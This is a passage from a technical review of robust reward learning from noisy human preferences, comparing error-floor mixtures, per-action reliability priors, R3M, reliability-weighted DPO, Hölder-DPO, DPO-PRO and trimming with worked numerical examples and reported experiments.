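That test isn't evidence against the mixture. Lee and colleagues changed the labels to 0.9y + 0.05, where y is 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other. They say they were following Christiano and colleagues and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). But Christiano and colleagues describe mixing random answers into the model's prediction, which gives the exact likelihood. Applying the same numbers to the labels instead gives conservative DPO's loss. The smoothing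 also corresponded to a flip rate of 5%, half the teacher's actual rate.

None of the six teachers combines softmax errors at low stakes with a constant minimum error rate at high stakes, as the mixture does. Lee and colleagues note that users can easily create teachers with several flaws, and this combination would be a good addition.

### Choosing ε

A fixed error rate ε, such as 10%, is the easiest choice, and it doesn't need to be very accurate. It mainly determines the gap at which discounting starts. An error is about equally likely to come from softmax and from chance when the gap is log(2/ε) noise units, which is roughly 3 for ε = 0.1, 4.6 for ε = 0.02 and 14.5 for ε = one in a million.

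If ε is too small, it removes the influence of the largest errors but not of somewhat smaller ones. Setting ε to one in a million was enough to protect the two-stakes estimate from an error at 10θ. But suppose the high-stakes choices involve 24 minutes, or 6θ, and one of the 100 is wrong. With the same ε, the estimate falls from 1.99 to 1.52, just as it does under plain softmax. With ε = 0.02, it stays at 2.07.

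If ε is too large, the learner attributes ordinary misjudgements to chance and overestimates how sharply choices follow value. In the two-stakes example, the estimate of θ is 2.47 with ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.24, random choices alone account for the 12% of low-stakes errors, and θ has no finite estimate. The assumed error floor must therefore stay below the error rate in any group of choices that the learner uses to measure value.

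A large ε also makes the learner respond slowly to clear evidence. One choice between two options can change the odds between two reward functions by a factor of at most (1 − ε/2)/(ε/2), however much is at stake. This limit is 99 for ε = 0.02, 19 for ε = 0.1 and 9 for ε = 0.2, so moving from even odds to 1000 to 1 takes at least two, three and four choices respectively.

It is better to measure the floor on choices with known answers, separately for each source of labels. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, generated some of their labels automatically by pairing random clips from human demonstrations with clips from the early agent and marking the demonstration as preferred. In a game where points are rare, both clips may earn nothing, or the agent's clip may be better. The error rate of these labels depends on the pairing rule and the quality of the demonstrations, so a value measured on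 human raters wouldn't apply.

The learner can also fit ε together with the reward, as Knox and colleagues did. But as the test for a tremble showed, the best-fitting ε can be zero if the record contains no large errors. If the learner keeps ε at zero, it makes no allowance for the next large error. Either refitting ε each time or using a prior solves this. With a uniform prior on the floor, the expected floor is still about 1% after 100 high-stakes choices without an error.

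### Why ε and β are hard to separate

Suppose the learner calibrates β on choices where saving four minutes is known to be worth 1, and the driver gets 12% of them wrong. Every row of the next table fits those choices perfectly.

| ε | β | Errors at 4 minutes | Errors at 8 minutes | Errors at 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 12% | 1.8% | 1 in 450 million |
| 0.02 | 2.07 | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
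| 0.10 | 2.47 | 12% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.20 | 3.66 | 12% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The ambiguity matters because a wrong ε changes the ratios between reward gaps, which rescaling can't correct. An error in β only rescales the learned reward, and both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues rescale the reward to a constant standard deviation anyway. Suppose a driver errs 12% of the time in one kind of choice and 6% in another. With ε = 0, the learner infers that the second gap is 1.4 times the first. With ε = 0.1, it infers a ratio of 1.8.

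Choices at eight minutes would easily rule out a random share of 20%, but not one of 2%. Even if the 12% were known exactly, distinguishing an error rate of 1.8% from one of 2.5% would take about 3,000 choices for 80% power at the 5% significance level. At 40 minutes, a single error is enough to reject ε = 0. If the true floor is 1%, 160 choices have an 80% chance of including at least one error.

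## Estimating how reliable each action is

A learner can give each action or comparison its own reliability weight, a number from 0 to 1, instead of using a single error rate for every action. It estimates all the weights together with the reward.

Estimating a separate reliability for each action creates more unknowns than observations. Suppose, in the two-stakes record without the large error, that each choice gets its own softmax coefficient between 0 and 1 and the learner maximises the likelihood. The 12 ordinary errors get a coefficient of 0, which treats them as coin flips, and the 188 correct choices get 1. The likelihood then keeps rising as θ grows, so θ has no finite estimate. The learner therefore needs a prior or penalty that discourages low coefficients, and the methods below differ mainly in the form it takes.

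### A softmax coefficient for each action

A more modest step is to learn one coefficient, β, for all actions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2014) puts a prior on β and estimates it jointly with the reward. The user no longer has to guess β, but one large error still lowers the estimated reliability of every action. The paper's tests don't show how much this matters. In one of them, the simulated demonstrators chose at random among the actions within a fixed distance of the best one, so they never made a large error.

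Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give each action its own coefficient α:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × Q-value), with α = exp(−γ²).

At α = 1 the model is ordinary softmax, and at α = 0 the action is random and gives no information about the reward. The new variable γ can be any real number, which makes it easier to choose a prior. A γ of 0 means full trust in the action, and a γ far from 0 means almost none. The prior is a Laplace distribution with density (b/2) exp(−b|γ|), a sharp peak at 0 and long tails.

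The algorithm repeats two steps until the reward stops changing:

1. Holding the reward fixed, it computes the posterior distribution of γ for each action and, from that, the average α.
2. Holding those averages fixed, it re-estimates the reward, so that actions with a small α have little influence.

The first step has no exact formula. Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which makes each posterior easier to sample. They report needing fewer than 80 samples on average, and usually fewer than 10 rounds of updates. For the second step they use the random-walk sampler from Ramachandran and Amir's original Bayesian method.

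#### Why a Gaussian prior discounts too little

Suppose the driver values four minutes at θ = 2 noise units and takes a route that is 40 minutes slower, so the stakes are 20. Softmax can explain this choice only if α is very small. The next table compares a Laplace prior with b = 1.5, the value Zheng and colleagues chose, with a Gaussian prior that has the same density at γ = 0. They matched the two priors this way in their experiments.

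| | Softmax (α = 1) | Gaussian prior on γ | Laplace prior on γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that α < 0.1 | 0 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Probability of the 40-minute error | 1 in 485 million | 0.2% | 4% |
| Average α after the error | 1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Downward pull on θ | 10 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The Gaussian prior already removes nine tenths of the error's influence on θ. But it assigns such low probability to very small values of α that the estimate of α is 0.11, which leaves the error with about four times as much influence as it has under the Laplace prior.

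The priors also imply different noise tails. An error at stakes u is plausible only if α is about 1/u or less, so |γ| must be at least √(log u). Under the Gaussian prior, the probability of this falls roughly as u^(−1.8), a power law. Under the Laplace prior, it falls roughly as exp(−1.5 √(log u)), which is slower than any power law. The pull of a large error therefore stays bounded under the Gaussian prior and eventually fades to zero under the Laplace prior, though very slowly.

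The Laplace prior also discounts ordinary actions. With the same numbers, the average α is 0.49 after a four-minute error and only 0.73 after a correct four-minute choice. α falls below 1 despite the sharp peak at γ = 0 because the algorithm averages over all plausible values of γ.

#### Tests on grids and taxis

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated grids where each square has a random cost. They drew α near 0.9 for most trajectories and near 0.1 for a random 10%. Their method beat both the Gaussian version and the original Bayesian method on all four measures, which covered reward accuracy, action ranking and detection of anomalous trajectories.

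The simulated anomalies came from the model the method assumes, softmax with a low coefficient, so the more reward an error lost, the rarer it still was. The test also used one α per trajectory, not one per action. This suits a demonstrator who is careless for a whole trip, but it wastes data when a careful driver slips once. For example, a trip with 20 correct turns at stakes of 2 and one wrong turn at stakes of 20 fits best with α = 0.11, so the correct turns lose nearly all their influence too.

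The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trajectories from Shenzhen, in an area with about 500 road segments. The researchers built a training set in which 10% of trajectories came from taxis without passengers or contained detours that people had labelled. They held out trips with passengers for testing. The method assigned higher probabilities to the held-out routes than the two alternatives did, and on data from four days it identified the empty taxis better than they did.

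Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows that the method can separate two kinds of driving without labels. It can't support their conclusion that sparse noise is common in real routing data, because they chose the 10% themselves. The driver of an empty taxi is looking for passengers, not making an error, so a low α here means only that the trip doesn't fit the shared reward.

The researchers set b to 1.5 and gave the logarithm of the prior half its normal weight, and they describe both values as carefully tuned. Detection on the taxi data was fairly stable as b varied from 0.5 to 4, but got worse at the upper end, where the prior allows fewer outliers.

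### A shift for each comparison

For pairwise comparisons, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M. It adds a separate shift h to the reward gap u of each comparison:

P(recorded answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + h))).

A positive shift explains a label that contradicts the reward. To keep most shifts at zero, the learner pays a penalty of λ|h| for each one (an ℓ1 penalty, as in the lasso). For a given reward, the best shift is

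h = max{log(1/λ − 1) − u, 0}.

When u is above the threshold log(1/λ − 1), the learner treats the comparison normally. When u is below it, the shift h raises u + h exactly to the threshold, so the comparison's weight in the gradient is λ, however badly the label contradicts the reward. In effect, R3M is ordinary training with each comparison's weight capped at λ instead of 1. The weight doesn't fade to zero as the contradiction grows, unlike in Hölder-DPO, the redescending loss from Fujisawa and colleagues.

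Applying the formula to the two-stakes record shows what the cap does. The table gives the estimates of θ.

| λ | No large error | One at 10θ | One at 30θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 1.99 | 1.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 4.28 | 3.66 | 2.99 |

A smaller λ protects the estimate better, but the large error's pull on the estimate is still λ times its stakes, so raising the stakes from 10θ to 30θ triples that pull. A small λ also caps the weight of the 12 ordinary errors. With λ = 0.1 and no large error, the shifts absorb errors that softmax should explain, and the fitted model predicts that the driver gets 1.4% of the four-minute choices wrong instead of the recorded 12%.

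#### What the theorem requires

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned reward is at most a constant times

(number of corrupted labels + number of state-action pairs) / number of comparisons.

The bound goes to zero if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the data set, but levels off at 2% of the constant if a fixed 2% of labels are wrong. More data from the same raters would normally contain proportionally more errors, so the first condition excludes the most common situation.

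The constant in the bound grows at least as fast as exp(2C), where C is the size of the largest shift. A rater is likely to prefer an answer that is 20 noise units worse only if the shift exceeds 20. The constant is then above 10¹⁷, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for errors of that size.

The theorem also doesn't show that the shifts help. It uses a penalty of 1/n relative to the average loss over n comparisons, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for h, where every shift is zero. The guarantee therefore also applies to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which can work despite a vanishing share of bounded errors.

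#### Results with robots and language models

The evidence for R3M is therefore mainly experimental. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots from comparisons and tried three kinds of error. For one kind, which is close to the worst case for a light-tailed model, they flipped the labels of the 4, 8 or 16 comparisons with the largest true reward differences in every batch of 64. The table shows the robots' returns under ordinary training and R3M, as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

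| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but mostly by less than the standard deviation across the ten runs. Both methods failed when 25% of the labels were wrong. R3M also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers picked the settings that gave the best robot, and for two of the three robots they chose from 81 combinations for R3M but only nine for ordinary training. The selected values of λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

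They also added the shifts to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on existing human comparisons. Claude 3 Sonnet judged its answers to 800 prompts against those it gave before preference training. The win rate rose from 59.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.1% with the shifts on dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone, so the improvements are plausible but not large. Filtering out doubtful comparisons and retraining did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but took twice the computation.

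R3M gave a nonzero shift to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude agreed with the human label less often on these comparisons than on the rest, which suggests that some of those labels were mistakes. The percentages depend on the choice of λ, so they are not estimates of the error rate.

### Weights that stay at exactly 1

Reliability-weighted DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses two of these problems. It leaves most comparisons untouched, and it can let a strongly contradicted one lose all of its pull. It uses the exact flip likelihood with a separate weight w for each comparison, where p(u) is again the softmax probability of the recorded answer:

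P(recorded answer) = w p(u) + (1 − w) p(−u).

The reliability weight w is the probability that the label matches the person's choice. At w = 1, the comparison trains the model as in ordinary DPO. At w = ½, the comparison has no effect, and at w = 0, the learner treats the label as reversed.

#### How the penalty works

The penalty depends on v = −log w, which is 0 for a fully trusted comparison and grows as trust falls. Two settings determine its shape: a cut c, which decides where distrust begins, and a saturation weight w_s, below which further distrust is free. Writing k = e^c − 1 and v_s = −log w_s, the penalty is

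k(v − v²/(2v_s)) for v up to v_s, and k v_s/2 beyond that.

The penalty starts with slope k, which keeps w at exactly 1 unless the contradiction is strong enough. The slope then falls steadily to zero. This is the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed for selecting variables in regression. An ℓ1 penalty would keep the same slope throughout, so it would bias the estimate of w even for the most obvious errors.

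Before updating the weights, the algorithm divides each reward gap by a robust measure of how spread out the gaps are, based on the median absolute deviation. Without this step, the growing gaps of a model in training would push more and more comparisons past the cut. If z is the rescaled gap, the first update leaves w at 1 when z is above −c and otherwise gives

w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|)).

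Later updates use the same formula with a smaller cut, because the slope of the penalty is lower once w has fallen. The table shows the weights for c = 1, w_s = 0.3 and a fixed gap.

| Rescaled gap z | First update | Later updates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.81 | settles at 0.71 |
| −4 | 0.64 | 0.53, 0.46, 0.38, 0.26, then 0 |

The algorithm first fits ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and training the model with them. It needs a reasonable starting point because the likelihood stays the same if the learner reverses every preference and treats every label as probably wrong. The penalty counts against this reversed solution, and starting from the ordinary fit keeps the algorithm away from it.

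With a lower saturation weight, no comparison's weight reaches zero. At c = 1 and w_s = 0.005, even the most extreme contradictions keep a weight of 0.61. They still can't distort the reward much, because for any fixed w between 0 and 1, a comparison's influence shrinks as the reward gap grows, as it does with a constant flip rate.

### Which errors a learner can detect

Even a learner that knows the true reward can't always tell whether a label is flipped. Suppose the reward gap between two options has size |d|, and reliable and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand. The best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it favours the worse option. This goes wrong when the person really did misjudge the options, or when a misjudgement and a flip cancelled out. Luo and colleagues show that the probability of misclassifying the label is

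1 / (1 + e^|d|),

which is the softmax error rate again. It is 38% at a gap of 0.5 noise units, 12% at 2, 0.7% at 5 and 1 in 22,000 at 10. Equal prior odds are generous for rare errors. When few labels are flipped, the gap has to be larger before a flip becomes the likelier explanation of a label that favours the worse option, just as only the costlier errors looked random under the mixture. Costly errors, which distort a softmax estimate most, are therefore also the easiest to find. No method can identify flips among close calls from one label per comparison.

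Finding every flip in a large data set is harder still. With n comparisons at gap |d| and equal prior odds, the expected number of misclassified labels is about n e^(−|d|), so keeping it below one requires a gap of at least log n. That is 5.3 noise units for 200 comparisons and 9.9 for 20,000. Luo and colleagues prove that if every gap is at least c log n for some constant c > 1, the best rule recovers all the flips with probability approaching 1 as n grows. If a fixed share of the gaps stays bounded, the probability of perfect recovery goes to zero.

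Undetected flips among close calls do limited damage. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, clear-cut comparisons determine the ratios between the weights, while close calls determine the weights' size relative to the noise. These flips therefore make the demonstrator look more careless but need not change what the demonstrator appears to want.

### Reliability weights in simulations

Luo and colleagues simulated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons at a time, with 10 or 50 reward weights, and flipped some labels. The next table compares four methods with a fit to the correct labels. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true reward weights, divided by the size of the true ones. The angle between the two sets of weights doesn't depend on their overall size. For the last three columns, the researchers flipped only labels with a true gap of at least 3.5, at overall rates of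 5% and 10%.

| Method | Relative error, 10–40% random flips | Relative error, no flips | Angle, clear-cut flips | Flagged labels that are flips | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.63 | 0.16 | 8.6° | – | – |
| Exact likelihood, one flip rate | 0.39 | 0.31 | 5.3° | – | – |
| Shifts with an ℓ1 penalty | 0.39 | 0.47 | 6.9° | 19% | 35% |
| Reliability weights | 0.38 | 0.18 | 5.3° | 91% | 0.8% |
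| Correct labels | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.5° | – | – |

The clear-cut flips most closely resemble rare large errors. Reliability weights found 95% of them and rarely flagged a clean label. The ℓ1 shifts, which R3M also uses, found 99% but flagged a third of the clean labels. When the researchers allowed flips at gaps as small as 1.5, the reliability weights found only 70% of the flips, which is consistent with the detection limit.

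For estimating the reward, however, the weights were hardly better than the exact likelihood with a single flip rate. The two methods performed almost equally under random flips and had nearly the same angle under clear-cut ones. The weights had their clearest advantage when no labels were wrong, because the single-rate method had to use a positive flip rate in that test. Reliability weights are therefore useful mainly for deciding which labels to check.

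All of these methods also had access to correct labels for a fifth of the comparisons, which the researchers used to choose the settings. When the cut was instead fixed in advance at 0.85, 1 or 1.25 and no reversals were possible, the relative error under random flips was between 0.48 and 0.52, which is better than ordinary DPO but well above the tuned result of 0.38.

### Reliability weights in language models

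For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a separate reward model to compare the fine-tuned model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, uses each comparison's reward gap to estimate whether the label is clean, flipped or a tie.

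| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO, true flip rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Conservative DPO, true flip rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The win rate of the reliability weights didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose, but finding the flips probably doesn't explain this. The method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the clean ones. Its settings also kept every weight above ½, so it never reversed a label. PLC-DPO did just as well, although it corrected flipped and clean labels at almost the same rate. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. Perhaps discounting labels that are hard for the model to fit improves the answers for some other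 reason, or removes errors that were already in the data.

The model trained with reliability weights and 30% flips did worse on held-out comparisons with their original labels. It ranked the right answer higher 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for ordinary DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO. Luo and colleagues point out that this accuracy doesn't track the quality of the generated answers here. The win rate is the better guide if the goal is a good chatbot, but the lower accuracy is a concern if the goal is to learn what people prefer.

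The results also depend on how long training lasts, because the weights come from the model's own reward gaps, which mean little early in training. After one pass through the data, the win rate with reliability weights still dropped from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped. The flags became more precise on the second pass, but with 10% of labels flipped, only about a quarter of the flagged labels had actually been flipped.

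### When the errors follow a pattern

Unlike the theorem for R3M, the theory behind reliability weights allows a fixed share of wrong labels. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Luo and colleagues prove that the ratios between the estimated feature weights converge to the true ratios, and that the method flags nearly all the flips above a threshold. The proof requires typical reward gaps to grow faster than log n, and the main theorems assume a smaller cut than any the researchers used. Another result covers some of the simulation settings but none of the language model settings.

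The proof also requires the first fit, before any reweighting, to point in roughly the right direction. Random flips usually satisfy this condition because they shrink the estimated reward without changing its direction. Flips that depend on the features of the options can violate it even when they are a minority.

Suppose passengers choose between routes on a screen, and each would pay 20 dollars to save 40 minutes. A display fault hides the tolls, so they always tap the faster route. The label is correct when that route is worth its toll, which is most of the time, and wrong when the toll is too high. The recorded choices therefore match those of a passenger who doesn't care about tolls. The first fit finds that passenger's reward, every label is consistent with it, and every reliability weight stays at 1. In Luo and colleagues' geometric description of the same situation, the method starts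 near the wrong reward and stays there if the flipped labels fill exactly the region where two rewards disagree.

A milder version appears in their simulations, where they concentrated the flips on comparisons with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had skewed distributions, flipping 10% of the labels this way left the ordinary DPO estimate 16° from the true reward. Reliability weights reduced the error to 14°, compared with 9° for a fit to the correct labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, every method fitted to the flipped labels was off by at least 58°.

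## Limiting outliers through the loss or by trimming

Mixtures, label-flip models and reliability weights all describe how bad choices arise. A learner can instead change how it fits the reward so that a few extreme choices can't move the estimate far. It still needs a setting that separates ordinary choices from extreme ones, and in the two-stakes example a poor setting can do more damage than the large error itself.

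### Losses that discount improbable choices

Maximum likelihood adds up log p over the record, where p is the model's probability for each recorded choice. The density-power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, uses powers of p instead of the logarithm. For a choice between two options, the loss is

p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ) − (1 + 1/γ) p^γ,

where γ is a positive number that the user sets. As γ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary maximum likelihood, apart from a constant.

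The gradient of the last term is the softmax gradient multiplied by a weight of p^γ. With γ = 0.5, a low-stakes error with a model probability of 0.11 has a weight of about 0.33. An error at stakes of 20 noise units has a probability of about 2 in a billion and a weight of about 0.00005.

On its own, the last term would discount the 12 four-minute errors much more than the 88 correct choices, so the learner would overestimate θ. The first two terms correct this. If P is the probability of the better option, the complete loss multiplies the softmax pull of a choice, right or wrong, by

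P^γ (1 − P) + (1 − P)^γ P.

This weight depends only on the stakes, so errors and correct choices at the same stakes get the same weight. With γ = 0.5, it is 0.42 for a four-minute choice and about 0.00005 for a 40-minute one. The learner therefore almost ignores every choice at stakes where the model predicts no errors. This loses little information, because correct choices at those stakes hardly affect a softmax estimate.

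The table gives the estimates of θ for the two-stakes record.

| γ | No large error | One at 10θ | One at 30θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (softmax) | 1.99 | 1.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

With γ = 0.1, an error that loses 40 minutes lowers the estimate more than one that loses two hours, so the estimator is redescending. A larger γ protects better against large errors but loses some information when the stakes vary. If half the choices involve four minutes and half eight, and θ = 2, an estimate with γ = 0.5 is about as precise as a softmax estimate from 15% fewer choices.

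### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues apply this idea to DPO in a method called Hölder-DPO, named after a family of divergences that includes ordinary likelihood, the density-power divergence and the γ-divergence. They chose the density-power divergence because it is the only one of the three that both redescends and yields an estimate of the share of flipped labels.

Ordinary DPO gives a flipped label a weight that doesn't fade to zero as the label becomes less probable. In Hölder-DPO the weight does fade to zero, because it contains the factor p^γ. Like ordinary DPO, four other variants are not redescending by the paper's classification. One of them, IPO, has a squared loss, and its influence is unbounded.

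Dr. DPO, another of the four, also appears to be redescending, although the paper concludes that it isn't. Fujisawa and colleagues write its objective as −b log(average of p^(1/b)), where b is a setting. Differentiating this multiplies each comparison's gradient by p^(1/b), divided by an average over the whole data set. That factor approaches zero as a label becomes more extreme.

#### What the default setting estimates

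The loss that Hölder-DPO minimises in practice is not the exact density-power loss. The exact version contains an integral that Fujisawa and colleagues consider intractable, so they replace it with an average over the recorded answers. They call this approximation coarse. For a single comparison, the result is

γp^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)p^γ,

which is the exact loss times γ, without the term for the answer that the person didn't give.

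The effect of the missing term depends on γ. At γ = 1, the loss is the squared error of the predicted probability minus a constant, and the two-stakes estimate is still 1.99. At γ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.33. At γ = 2, the default in the experiments, the losses for an answer and for its opposite always add up to −1, so random flips shrink the differences in loss between reward functions without changing which one is best. The learner can therefore handle any random flip rate below 50% without being given the rate.

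However, with γ = 2 the loss no longer measures how sharply choices follow value. In the two-stakes record, the 88 correct choices at low stakes outweigh the 12 errors, and θ grows without limit. As with the epsilon-random model, the learner learns which option is better but not by how much. This matters a great deal if the learned reward has to settle trade-offs, but it may not matter for a chatbot, because training stops after a few passes through the data and a good answer only has to score higher than a bad one.

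#### Estimating the share of bad labels

After training, Hölder-DPO estimates the share of bad labels from the fitted probabilities of the recorded answers. Its formula simplifies to

1 − average(p) × average(p^γ) / average(p^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every good label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the result equals the share of flipped labels. The method then flags that share of the comparisons, starting with those whose labels have the lowest probability.

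The estimate assumes that flipped labels are very improbable under the true model. This is reasonable for rare large errors, but the estimate also needs unflipped labels to be probable, and labels for close calls are not. The two-stakes record without the large error contains no flipped labels, only 12 ordinary misjudgements among 200 choices. The formula still gives about 6%, which is the share of misjudgements.

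In the first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 comparisons labelled by a sentiment classifier and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO achieved a higher average reward than the other methods at every flip rate. It estimated the flip rate accurately up to 20%, but its estimate was 24% when the true rate was 40%. The table shows how this depended on γ when 40% of labels were flipped. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

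| γ | Average reward | Estimated share | Flagged labels that are flips | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The best setting was γ = 6, but a user who didn't know the true flip rate could not have picked it from the estimated shares. The average reward varied little for γ ≥ 2, so the choice of γ matters more for cleaning data than for training a model.

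Larger models gave similar results. On multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with ordinary DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 64.7%, 62.0% and 60.2%. On a curated set of dialogues, Hölder-DPO identified the flipped labels almost perfectly.

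These tests suited the method because they had few flipped labels on nearly equal pairs, which no method can identify from a single label. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs of reviews with nearly equal sentiment scores. In the curated dialogues, GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, which probably made them easy to tell from the rejected ones.

The researchers also applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's HH data set of human comparisons without flipping any labels, and it estimated that about 25% of the labels were bad. Removing the flagged comparisons improved every method they retrained, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. This is good evidence that the flagged comparisons were unhelpful for training, but not that a quarter of the labels were reversed. The flagged examples the researchers read were often harmful requests that a model should refuse,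 with two answers that both supplied the information. Neither answer is right, so either could be labelled as the better one. The researchers also acknowledge that the method treats the majority's opinion as the truth, which makes it unsuitable for questions on which people legitimately disagree.

#### A robust loss that ignores outliers in name only

Some losses guard against a different problem. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose DPO-PRO, which prepares for the worst case within a small range around each recorded preference. The preference has to be a score q between 0 and 1, such as the share of raters who preferred the first answer. The worst case is the one that raises the loss most. If the model favours the second answer, it is

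q + √(ρq(1 − q)), up to a maximum of 1,

where ρ sets the size of the range.

If 90% of raters prefer the first answer, the model strongly disagrees, and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO trains as if 99.5% of raters had preferred the first answer. It increases the weight of the label that contradicts the model, whereas a redescending loss would reduce that weight. The increase makes sense as protection against an overconfident model, and it adds almost no computation. But DPO-PRO does nothing about an isolated flipped label, because with a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the range has zero width, and the loss is exactly ordinary DPO.

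### Dropping the least likely choices

Trimming removes suspicious choices altogether. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose the reward weights θ and the set S of choices to keep at the same time, so as to maximise

Σ log P(choice | θ), summed over the choices in S,

where S contains a share 1 − ε of the n choices. Here ε is the share of the data that may be corrupt, and the user has to supply it.

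Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the (1 − ε)n choices most probable under the current θ and refitting θ to them. It stops once the likelihood improves by less than ε². This finds an approximate stationary point, which may not be the best solution overall.

In the two-stakes record with one 40-minute error, the result depends heavily on how many of the 200 choices the learner drops.

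| Choices dropped | Errors left at four minutes | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.38 |
| 20 | 0 | infinite |

Dropping the least likely choice removes the 40-minute error and restores the estimate of 1.99. The next least likely choices are the ordinary errors, which are the learner's only evidence of how often the driver misjudges a four-minute difference. Dropping 20 choices removes all 13 errors and seven correct choices. The remaining choices contain no errors, so the likelihood keeps rising with θ.

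Trimming twenty choices removes 10% of the record, the same share as in the mixture that assumed 10% random choices. That mixture gave an estimate of 2.47 because it attributes an error to chance only to the extent that the error is implausible under softmax. Trimming removes a fixed number of choices, even if some of them are plausible under softmax.

Dropping too few choices is also a problem. If the record contains two 40-minute errors and the learner drops one, the estimate is 1.27 again. If the record contains none, dropping one choice removes an ordinary error and raises the estimate from 1.99 to 2.08, a small loss of accuracy in return for the protection. A sensible learner would drop only slightly more choices than the number of large errors it expects, and check whether the estimate jumps as the number of dropped choices changes.

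Mandal and colleagues limit the length of the reward-weight vector, which would keep an over-trimmed estimate finite. In the example, θ would rise to the limit, so its value would reflect the user's assumption rather than the driver's behavior.

#### What the guarantee for trimming covers

The theorem allows an adversary to inspect the data and change a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the descriptions of the options. Before trimming, the algorithm uses a robust estimate of how the features vary to put them on a common scale and filter out extreme values. With enough data, the error in the reward weights is then roughly proportional to ε. Unlike the theorem for R3M, this one is meant for a fixed share of bad labels, but the error doesn't vanish with more data.

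The result requires uniform coverage, meaning that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. Mandal and colleagues also give results for data that only cover what a good policy would do. The loss in reward then grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε, depending on the exact condition. If 1% of the data is corrupt, the rate is 0.01 under uniform coverage and 0.1 or 0.32 under the weaker conditions, before multiplying by constants.

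The theorem shows that trimming is sound in principle, but its bound is too large to be useful for high-stakes choices, where options differ enormously. Under uniform coverage, the bound contains the factor exp(2L), where L limits the size of an option's features. At L = 10 this factor is already about 500 million. The experimental evidence is also thin, since the paper reports only preliminary grid-world simulations and no experiments with language models.

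#### Dropping whole demonstrations

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) trim whole demonstrations in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*. The user sets M, the number of demonstrations to trust. The learner gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to M. It gives more weight to demonstrations that add less entropy, or unpredictability, to the policy it learns.

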